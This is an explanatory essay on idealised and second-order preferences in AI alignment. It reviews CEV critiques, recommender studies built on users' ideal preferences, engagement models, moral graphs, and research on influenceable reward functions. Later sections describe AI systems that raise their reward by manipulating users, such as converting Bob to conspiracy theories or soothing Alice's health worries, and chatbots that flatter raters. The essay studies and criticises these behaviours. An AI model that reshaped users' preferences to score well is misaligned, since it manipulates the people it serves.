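The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the possible solutions and finds problems with all of them. The least controversial condition to impose is full information, but a being that knew everything relevant might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.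 Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Information can also change people without settling whether the change is an improvement. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, they would call this brainwashing, but afterwards they think the novel opened their eyes. As in Enoch's objection to idealising, there is no independent fact to show which judgement is right.

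A designer could let people's current views set the conditions for idealised reflection, but this has two problems. People are divided about how to reflect, just as they are about smoking. Their current views about reflection would also go unexamined while all their other views were examined, so someone who approved of never hearing opposing arguments would remain ignorant of them.

The remaining option is to use the conditions people would favour after idealisation, which is circular. If I is a procedure, I(N) is the Nadia it produces, and C gives the procedure that a person would choose, then the requirement is

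C(I(N)) = I.

Suppose a month alone would turn Nadia into someone who trusts solitude, while a month of long dinners with friends would turn her into someone who trusts company. Both procedures satisfy the equation, although they may lead to different values. Brainwashing that left her grateful for it would also satisfy the equation. The equation is still a useful test for ruling out procedures she would regret.

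One reply is that many reflection procedures may reach the same conclusions, or at least agree on some. Carlsmith himself doubts that any plausible idealised version of him would devote the world's resources to eating bricks. Since CEV acts only on agreement, it could act on these limited points and take no action on the rest.

Another reply is to take small steps and let each version of a person approve the next. Nadia might begin by removing exhaustion and the fear of losing her job, then let the rested Nadia decide what to change next. This seems right for the early steps, but it gets harder once the obvious improvements have been made. Some people would continue anyway, reasoning that they lose nothing if reflection has no single endpoint. That holds only for people with few firm convictions, because others could lose theirs to a procedure that had no special authority.

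Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisors and that people still have to choose. When a friend worried that his idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. An AI built on this view would tell Nadia what her extrapolated selves recommend and why, then let her decide, as Yudkowsky's rule for human friends requires. It could not leave the choice to each person in this way for decisions that affect billions of people at once, which are the ones CEV was meant for.

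### A missing account of wisdom

Alex Flint, who has worked on AI safety, raised a different objection, that CEV assumes the right changes would make people wiser but has no theory of what can become wiser or how. Flint imagines extrapolating a robot vacuum cleaner by giving it a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planning algorithm. It would clean more floors but never wonder whether clean floors matter. People sometimes revise their goals when they understand more, and Flint thinks designers need to know what makes this possible before they can preserve that ability in a model of a person.

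The result of reflection also depends on the world in which the extrapolated person lives. Suppose engineers who believe in astrology build a simulation in which the planets really control people's lives. Someone who spends centuries there will come out believing firmly in astrology. Engineers today may hold equally bad assumptions without seeing them. In Flint's view, each design choice requires some of the wisdom that the system was supposed to provide.

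Yudkowsky answers that the first version need not be perfect. He also suggests building an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions, then asking it to carry out CEV. Flint replies that if nobody has a clear idea of what it means to grow wiser, the AI will find no clear meaning behind the instruction. Defenders of indirect methods point out that people can often recognise a good way of learning values without being able to write the values down, so each step back may still make the problem easier. Flint's objection is most serious when the idealised reflection goes so far that people today can no longer judge the result.

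Some researchers reject the aim of acting on idealised preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they share a single extrapolated volition, but the story assumes that their views would converge, which is the point in dispute.

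*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, accepts that current behaviour is a poor target but argues against waiting for a solution to extrapolation. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, because it says almost any set of goals needs them. CEV already includes the first two, since nobody can know more or think better without them. The approaches differ most clearly on honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, while one bound by the minimum standard would not. The standard is easier to check than anyone's extrapolated wishes, but it is an imposed condition in Franklin and colleagues' sense, and it leaves open whether an honest, competent AI should order Nadia's cigarettes.

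### What findings about people would change

Yudkowsky distinguished people as they are from the "humane" people they wish they were, and hoped that extrapolating this wish would make the result kinder. Surveys of what people want to want suggest a starting point he might not have expected. Sun and Goodwin's participants cared more about becoming less anxious than about becoming more compassionate, so the result might be a calmer humanity with much the same morals. Any moral improvement might have to come from the first condition, knowing more, instead of the third, being more like the people they wish they were.

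Professional philosophers' verdicts depended on which case they saw first, so the answer from a single simulated path of reflection could be an accident of the order of the arguments. An AI could try many orders and treat the variation in answers as spread. If Nadia quit at the end of 95 paths out of 100, her wish to quit would look robust, but if she quit in only 55, the AI should leave the matter to her. It should also exclude any path that relied on methods she rejects, such as hidden messages in her videos, even if every such path led her to quit.

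Deciding when to stop reflection is harder. The students in Benjamin's experiment were still becoming more consistent when it ended, so a rule of stopping once answers no longer change would have required them to continue. But Delaney's shoppers often stopped changing their choices before they had found what they liked best, so stable answers don't prove success. Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests stopping when Nadia would no longer agree with the result if someone explained it to her. Researchers could test that directly, provided they explained the result without talking her into it.

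When people disagree, weighing their preferences by strength requires a scale that compares strength reliably between people, and no survey in this field has one. Suppose 60 people favour a policy with a strength of 1 each, and 10 people oppose it with a strength of 8. The opponents win by 80 to 60. But if their true strength is 5, and they answered 8 because they use the top of rating scales more freely, they should lose by 50 to 60. The discussion groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved further apart as they talked, which suggests that growing up "together" could produce several separate agreements, depending on who grew up with whom.

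### Approximating extrapolation with language models

A language model could produce a rough extrapolation with little effort by predicting what Nadia would say after a month of thought. Some of the techniques already exist for other purposes. *Think Again!* (2025) uses one to extend a model's stated opinions rather than a person's, by showing the model its earlier answer to a question of opinion and asking it to confirm or change the answer and explain why. The instructions include an example in which reconsidering leads from a slight tax increase for high earners to a significant one. This could suggest which way to move, so anyone who adapted the method to Nadia would need to vary the examples.

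*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes experiments that give people some control over how a model interprets them. In the main studies, 450 people chose between options in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. In one version, people saw written statements of what the model had inferred about the three dimensions that seemed to matter most to them, and could affirm or remove each statement. The researchers then compared predictions made with and without this kind of feedback, favouring pairs of options on which the predictions differed.

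This resembles Yudkowsky's "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", although it deals with what people prefer now. The choice-blindness experiments suggest one more check, in which researchers add a few false statements and count how many people remove them. If most people affirm the false ones, their approval of the true ones means little.

Blair and colleagues used a language model to lead people through actual reflection, and the results of such reflection can be compared with a model's predictions. Researchers could ask several hundred people to describe their habits and rate how they would ideally feel about them. A model would predict what each person's ideal ratings would be a month later, and the researchers would keep the predictions secret so they didn't sway anyone. The participants would spend the month reflecting, rate their habits again, and say whether they endorsed any change.

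If 80 percent gave the same ratings as before, a model that always predicted "no change" would be right 80 percent of the time. A useful model would have to identify many of the other 20 percent and predict whether their ratings rose or fell, without wrongly predicting changes for the rest. Success would justify trusting the model with short extrapolations like this. But if it predicted a wish that Nadia would reach only after centuries of thought, we couldn't check the prediction by asking her.

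## AI systems trained on ideal or considered preferences

Developers can train a model on people's ideal preferences by asking them what they would ideally want today, which is easier than predicting what they would want after a month of reflection. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Christian Wheeler, a co-author, had earlier worked with DeMarree on measuring desired attitudes.

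### Recommending what people would ideally read

The researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They then answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The second question comes close to measuring a second-order preference, although some people may have answered it by thinking about what they ought to read.

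Khambatta and colleagues picked 10 articles for which people's actual and ideal ratings differed widely. For each article, they trained two random forests, one to predict actual ratings and one to predict ideal ratings. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. The inputs were people's read-now and save-for-later answers for the other 42 articles. The predictions were rough, off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article a model ranked first was among the three the person rated highest at least 55 percent of the time, compared with the 30 percent expected from guessing.

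Next, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation for one of the other 10. Depending on their group, it was the article the models predicted they would most *actually* want to read, the one they would most *ideally* want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two predictions picked different articles:

| | Actual-preference recommendation | Ideal-preference recommendation |
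|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The figures in all but the first and last rows are averages on a seven-point scale. For example, the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

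The new participants never gave an ideal rating, so they weren't trying to live up to one when they said they felt better off. But an article about personal finance looks more useful than one about a scandal, and people may have reported how useful such an article is supposed to be rather than how much it helped them. The study did not check whether anyone used the tips they read.

One article in one session also can't show whether people would keep using such a service. A person might welcome one article about pensions but soon tire of them. Everyone had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, and the only alternative was a random article from the same 10. On a real platform, people who scroll past the recommended article get nothing from it. The researchers did find that the benefits were similar for people who had chosen the article and people who hadn't. Because the researchers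 had picked articles with large gaps between actual and ideal ratings, the effects would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed.

One of their eleven predictions failed. They expected actual-preference recommendations to leave people keener to read similar articles, but found no clear difference. Among people who turned down the recommended article and then had to read it, those given an ideal-preference recommendation were keener to read similar ones. Like Delaney's shoppers, these readers may have been too pessimistic about something they rarely tried. The evidence that people who had chosen their article differed from those who hadn't was borderline (p = 0.05), so this result needs replicating.

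*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that current recommenders cannot track second-order preferences because they rely mainly on behaviour, and that a better system could hardly avoid asking its users what they want. Khambatta's study suggests that a platform might not need to ask everyone. It used ideal ratings from 898 people to make guesses about thousands of others. Those others still had to say what they would read or save, though, and clicks might not work as well.

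### Why longer visits can mislead

Many platforms choose what to show by predicting engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this could harm users even if a platform's only goal were to make them happy. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

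Each user in their model has two systems of preference. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to visit the platform at all, and whether to stay whenever an item fails to grip system 1. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
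- *W* is what system 2 would get from spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that it gains nothing more, but system 1 prolongs the visit by p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

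expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. Suppose Nadia opens a video app for which v = 2 and W = 1:

| | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| q = 0.8, p = 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |
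| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |

A user who watches ten videos may get a utility of 10 from the visit or none at all, and the platform can't tell which from the visit's length. If it makes its videos steadily more moreish, meaning harder to stop watching, her visits will grow longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero utility. A browser extension that reordered the videos for her benefit would have the same problem if it learned only from how long she watched.

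Moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that appeal strongly to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If v is 2 + p instead of 2 in the example, and q stays at 0.8, then as p increases, the value of a visit rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. A feature such as autoplay could therefore help with some kinds of content and do harm with others.

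The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. It also contains no second-order preferences, since both systems respond to videos and neither has preferences about the other. If Nadia's system 2 preferences reflected a belief that every evening must be productive, the model would count a pleasant hour of comedy as a loss.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

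*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person first. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. That question measures a first-order preference, stated after considering the tweet, rather than a preference about preferences.

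The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this kind of ranking, so for political tweets at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

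Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side and tweets by the other side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

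So people can reflect on their political hostility and still want to read more of it. The pattern may differ for race and religion. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. About half of DeMarree's students wished they felt more positive towards African Americans. People may reject a racial bias more readily than a political one, though these studies used different measures and none compared the two directly.

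The simulated feed had few tweets to draw on, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them. People might accept polite tweets from opponents if there were more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. But the researchers chose this rule, not the users. To leave such trade-offs to users, a designer would have to know how users weigh values against each other in an ideal feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that little is known about this.

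### Letting people choose their algorithm

A platform could let its users choose between several algorithms instead of judging what they ideally want. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people can recognise which algorithm serves them better. The experiment used lotteries instead of media so that Schleef could measure what each option was worth to each person.

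Schleef measured how much risk each of 284 Americans was willing to take. The participants then made twenty choices from ranked lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. For ten of the choices, an algorithm ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the person's attitude to risk. For the other ten, a "platform" algorithm favoured lotteries that appealed to the person but cost little to provide. Participants knew the algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". Finally, they received $1 and could spend some of it to raise their chance of getting one algorithm rather than the other for ten more choices.

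The platform algorithm hurt participants, who picked lotteries worth $0.57 less to them on average when using it. They seemed to notice a difference between the algorithms, since they took the top lottery 45 percent of the time with the better one and 21 percent with the other. On average they paid 14 cents towards the better one, but how much a person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef had also set the price so high that the extra winnings could not justify paying anything.

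Choosing between media feeds could be even harder than choosing between lotteries, because a lottery player has no reason to wish she wanted something other than better prizes. Nadia would have to judge both whether a feed suits her and which of her preferences it suits. A menu offering "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" would not help her much. She could at least disagree with written statements of what a system has inferred about her, like the ones people could affirm or remove in *From Weights to Words*.

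### Reward models built from conversation

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most prominent method, they fit the reward model to many people's comparisons between answers. Blair and colleagues instead built a separate reward model for each person from a reflective dialogue. After a person had discussed a few examples of the character picking apples, the system selected the example for which its prediction was least certain and asked the person to judge that one too. Probabilities of 0.55 for "respectful" and 0.45 for "disrespectful" would give an uncertainty of 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would give 0.1. A language model then served as the person's reward model by using the whole conversation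 to judge new examples on their behalf.

In the apple study, these models matched people's own judgements 68 percent of the time, after adjusting for how common each answer was. Models built from the same kind of examples and explanations, but without the reflective questions, matched them 59 percent of the time. In the study of self-driving cars, the figures were 65 and 53 percent.

For comparison, Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network on everybody's judgements about respect. It was 48 percent accurate, no better than guessing, because people meant such different things by the word. Networks trained on 30 judgements from a single person reached 59 percent, while the dialogue reached 68 percent with only four examples. The networks did better than the dialogue on the self-driving car, where people agreed more, with 79 percent for individual networks and 77 percent for a shared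 one. Reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree and there is little data about each of them. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

The dialogue could raise the score by changing people's values as well as by uncovering values they already held. Several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect, and 7 of the 21 went through the examples a second time after changing their view. If a person adopts a feature because the system mentioned it, her later judgements will be easier for the system to predict.

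### Preferences as evidence of values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences, even well-considered ones, are the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values. They describe a decision in three stages. Nadia, choosing between a novel and her phone, might first *evaluate* how absorbing, relaxing and worthwhile each would be. She then *commensurates* these judgements, weighing them against one another for that evening, and finally *decides*. Commensuration can fail, because sometimes neither option is better and they aren't equally good either.

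A system that records only that Nadia preferred the novel has little basis for guessing whether she would also prefer a documentary to her phone. If it also records that she wanted to be absorbed in a story, it can make a better guess. A list of second-order preferences would have the same limitation unless it included her reasons. Those reasons would also help with Bruckner's problem of counting the same consideration twice.

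Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already use preferences as evidence. People who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more. A rater may like being flattered and still give a higher rating to the answer that corrects him. The model learns an approximation of the standards raters apply, even if its developers describe the process as learning human preferences.

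Aiming for informed preferences solves part of the problem, because it allows for people who are still finding out what they like. But people's preferences also change as they adapt to poverty, oppression or addiction, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training a general-purpose assistant to meet the standard of a *good assistant*. It would admit uncertainty about what a person values and recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. When two options are hard to compare, it would inform her and leave the choice to her.

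This is a good description of the assistant many people would want, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to order cigarettes. One good assistant might order them without comment, and another might first mention that she has been trying to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively on the standard for a good assistant. But people will disagree about this case. Nadia's own view of how an assistant should treat her requests is a meta-preference, and it seems odd to settle the question without asking her about it.

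### Moral graphs and thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) objects to meta-preferences more directly. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preference models by correcting for bias, excluding choices made under addiction, or adding preferences about preferences. It argues that each repair needs a judgement from outside the model, such as what counts as full information. A researcher could also ask about infinitely many comparisons, so to find out whether someone values integrity, she must already know that questions about telling painful truths are relevant.

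They also object to lists of values in plain language, such as "be helpful". Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI system told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't determine which response is right, and adding "but be safe" may have unforeseen effects.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These specify what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another and to people's reasons. Philosophers call a concept such as *honest* "thick" because, unlike *good*, it describes as well as praises. In one version, a value must matter for its own sake, so "acquiring wealth" would not qualify, but a way of caring for one's family might.

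Moral graph elicitation, a method from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, is the main working example of this approach. It treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In one case, a language model interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. After reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether she had a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

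The participants then compared pairs of values and judged whether someone would become wiser by following one instead of the other in that situation. Their judgements form a graph of values, with arrows leading to the wiser ones. An algorithm uses the arrows to find the values the group as a whole considers wisest. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

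A judgement about wisdom is close to a meta-preference because it concerns which values to hold. But participants judge what would make someone wiser, so they could favour a value they don't want to adopt themselves. Their agreement that the process was fair is better evidence of its legitimacy than of its validity. A participant who thinks people should simply obey the Bible may feel that the interviewer has replaced his value with a milder one, or he may accept the new wording as his own without noticing the change, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

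Thick models also need judgements from outside, since someone must decide what qualifies as a value. Edelman and colleagues accept this and prefer to state such assumptions openly. They also concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that methods which ask communities to define their values leave that work to the communities, and may serve less organised ones worse.

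### What developers say they aim for

Some developers have written similar aims into the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that technology can serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that Claude should not do this. When someone relies heavily on Claude, the constitution tells it to consider whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to consider users' unstated goals and to help users rather than flatter them. This requirement is weaker because an unstated goal may be an ordinary first-order preference.

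Edelman and colleagues classify both companies' approaches as values in plain text. The difficulty in their exam example is that a model has to guess whether the student, on reflection, would endorse a refusal or say that she had two other exams that week and knew what she was doing.

A developer could measure how often the guess is right by asking a random sample of users, a week after a conversation, whether they were glad of the help and what they would have wanted instead. Ratings given straight after an answer would be less useful, because people may reward flattery, which goes against the model's instructions in the document. The survey should include people who stopped using the product, since in Kleinberg's model the users who have the worst time are the ones who leave.

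### Paternalism and lost revenue

Khambatta and colleagues argue that their system serves each person's own ideals, even though showing people articles meant to improve them when they would rather read gossip may seem paternalistic. The system learns what each person would ideally want, whereas ordinary "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension by default, require an official to decide what is good for everyone.

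Their data support this reply only partly. In the training study, people gave an average ideal rating of 68 to the article the system picked for them, and 65 to the article with the highest average ideal rating, which the researchers could have recommended to everybody. Personalisation helped more with actual ratings, raising the average from 52 to 59. People's ideals about this small set of articles were apparently quite similar, so the system was mostly recommending what people in general thought worth reading.

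Unless a disowned taste for gossip counts for nothing, as Frankfurt might say, the loss of enjoyment deserves some weight too. The training study gives a rough idea of what is at stake. It includes 448 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles:

| | Average actual rating | Average ideal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Article picked for actual preferences | 57 | 50 |
| Article picked for ideal preferences | 52 | 65 |

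Assuming that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other, the second article has the higher combined score unless actual preferences receive more than about 77 percent of the weight. That assumption is doubtful, since nobody has established a common scale for the two kinds of preference. A better model of actual preferences might also have found articles that people wanted to read much more.

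The best answer to the charge of paternalism is probably to let people decide how much their ideals should count. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting users ask, for example, for more articles about retirement savings and fewer about celebrities. *Recommended Selves* also proposes that the system explain why it shows each item. Someone like Bethel's Porsche enthusiast, who decides on reflection to drop his ideal and keep his desire, could then tell the system to stop using his ideals.

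Companies may object that switching to ideal recommendations would lose them money. In Khambatta's experiment, ideal recommendations reduced the number of people who chose the article by 23 percent, from 52 to 40 in every hundred. People said they would pay 35 cents a month more, but they didn't have to pay it, and almost half of the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. If advertising income fell in proportion to clicks, a company that earned more than about $1.50 a month per user from advertising would lose money by switching, even if it could charge every user the amount she said she would pay.

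In Kleinberg's model, a company still has some reason to change, because users eventually abandon a service that wastes their time. But the company could keep moreishness just below the point at which Nadia quits, and her visits would be nearly as long as possible while she got almost nothing from them. Schleef suggests that platforms could charge for better recommendations. But the amount his participants paid didn't depend on how much they gained, so a company might earn as much from a feed it merely advertised as serving people's ideals.

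Edelman and colleagues propose that an intermediary acting for thousands of users negotiate with companies and pay them according to how much their services improved users' lives, judged by the users' own values. A fitness company, for instance, would earn money from members who stayed healthy but not from those who signed up and never came. This would reward companies for benefiting users if someone could measure the benefit, but companies would then have a strong incentive to influence how users answered the questions used to measure it.

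## Meta-preferences as limits on how an AI may change people

A company that earns money by satisfying its users can serve them better or make them easier to satisfy. A machine-learning system can do the latter without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and if people's preferences respond to what a system shows them, changing those preferences can be a way to score well. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by making its users more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that better predictions may therefore mean that the system has learned more about its users, that the users have changed on their own, or that the system has changed their behaviour in ways that raise its score.

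Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly, feel content and approve of how the assistant had changed her, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

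### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often model such tasks as a Markov decision process. At each step a system observes the state of the world, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in total, and one reward function applies throughout. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, to the things the system can affect. An action leads to a new state of the world and a new cognitive state with probability

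T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. Any of these functions can score any action, so the model can represent what Alice thinks today about how the assistant should treat her after she has changed. θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn from people's feedback can't reliably separate them. A change in θ is therefore not always a change in preference.

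In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which keeps or restores his original outlook. The original Bob gives 10 points for each step at which the AI leaves him alone and −100 for each step of conspiracy theories. The believer gives 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for being left alone. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the totals over three steps are:

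| What the AI does | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the believer | Each step judged by Bob as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves him alone | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The two Bobs rank the policies in opposite orders. In the last column, the AI accepts one bad score from the original Bob to get a run of good ones from the believer. Over H steps, converting him earns 100(H − 1) − 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 10H, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

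Adding up these scores assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong. In their example, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but a system that picks the highest total still changes the person, because the changed self scores both options higher.

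### Which self each training method serves

Developers who assume that preferences stay fixed still choose between these selves, usually without noticing. The choice depends on when people give the feedback and how far ahead the system plans:

| Training method | Whose scores the system maximises | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A recommender maximises engagement over a long period | The person at each moment | Converts him |
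| A chatbot learns from ratings people give after reading its answers | The person at the end | Converts him |
| A system learns what someone wants, then acts on that for a long time | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one |
| A system considers only its next step | The person now | The same, depending on his outlook at the time |

These matches are approximate. Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that a system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes. Chatbot training also fits the last row if each answer counts as a single step. Still, the second row helps explain why chatbots flatter people. If a rater judges an answer after reading it, an answer that wins the rater over can score as well as one that helps.

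A system that serves the preferences a person starts with gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it can trap people in those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns a man's preferences while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits, even if he would have come to question them himself. Such a system can also change people in ways they come to hate. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, and he will then dislike the life and be unable to get the system to stop.

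Making a system plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution either. It would protect Bob, whose conversion yields a gain only at the third step, but it would encourage clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. A system can also plan further ahead than it seems to. If a recommender picks each video to maximise the length of the whole visit, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can in principle learn the same long-term strategy as a system built to plan.

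### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that avoids having to choose a self. A policy π is acceptable only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by that self's standards. Among the acceptable policies, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

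In the table, Bob's original self scores being shown conspiracy theories at −300 and inaction at 30, so the AI must leave him alone. If he came to believe the theories, he would score inaction at −300, but this doesn't count against inaction because it is the baseline. That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is scrolling on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores follow the same pattern as Bob's, so the rule also forbids the nudge, which many people would think harmless or even kind.

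The rule does sometimes allow the AI to act. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible future Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may then encourage either career. But a person could become many different selves, and each one has a veto. Suppose each self has a 95 percent chance of approving some helpful action, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve is about 90 percent with two selves, 36 percent with 20, and less than 1 percent with 100. Real selves would agree more often than that because they have so much in common, but a single dissenter is still enough to block the action. If Nadia could one day become a contented smoker who resents having quit, her assistant isn't allowed to help her quit, however much she wants to.

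Inaction is also hard to define for some systems. A social media feed has to show its posts in some order, and someone must decide which order counts as doing nothing.

### Asking before changing someone

Bob and Diana might still differ in what they want to become. Diana may lie on the sofa wishing she were someone who goes running, while Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such meta-preferences directly, and suggest using reward functions that score the change from one self to another.

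That would help, but it matters how a system uses the score. Suppose Bob adds a one-time score of −500 for becoming a believer. A system that adds up the scores from each step will leave him alone if it plans seven steps ahead but convert him if it plans eight, because by then the believer's high scores outweigh the −500. Bob's objection can protect him however far ahead the system plans only if it works as a limit on what the system may do.

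Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome from unwelcome changes without knowledge of people's meta-preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that penalised every shift in taste would keep him as he is, which they also count as a harm. They propose that a recommender tell people how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they are about to see.

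Consent would have to cover the method as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. They also cite the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. Nadia's objection to hidden messages in her videos goes further than the draft Act, since she would object even if the messages improved her health.

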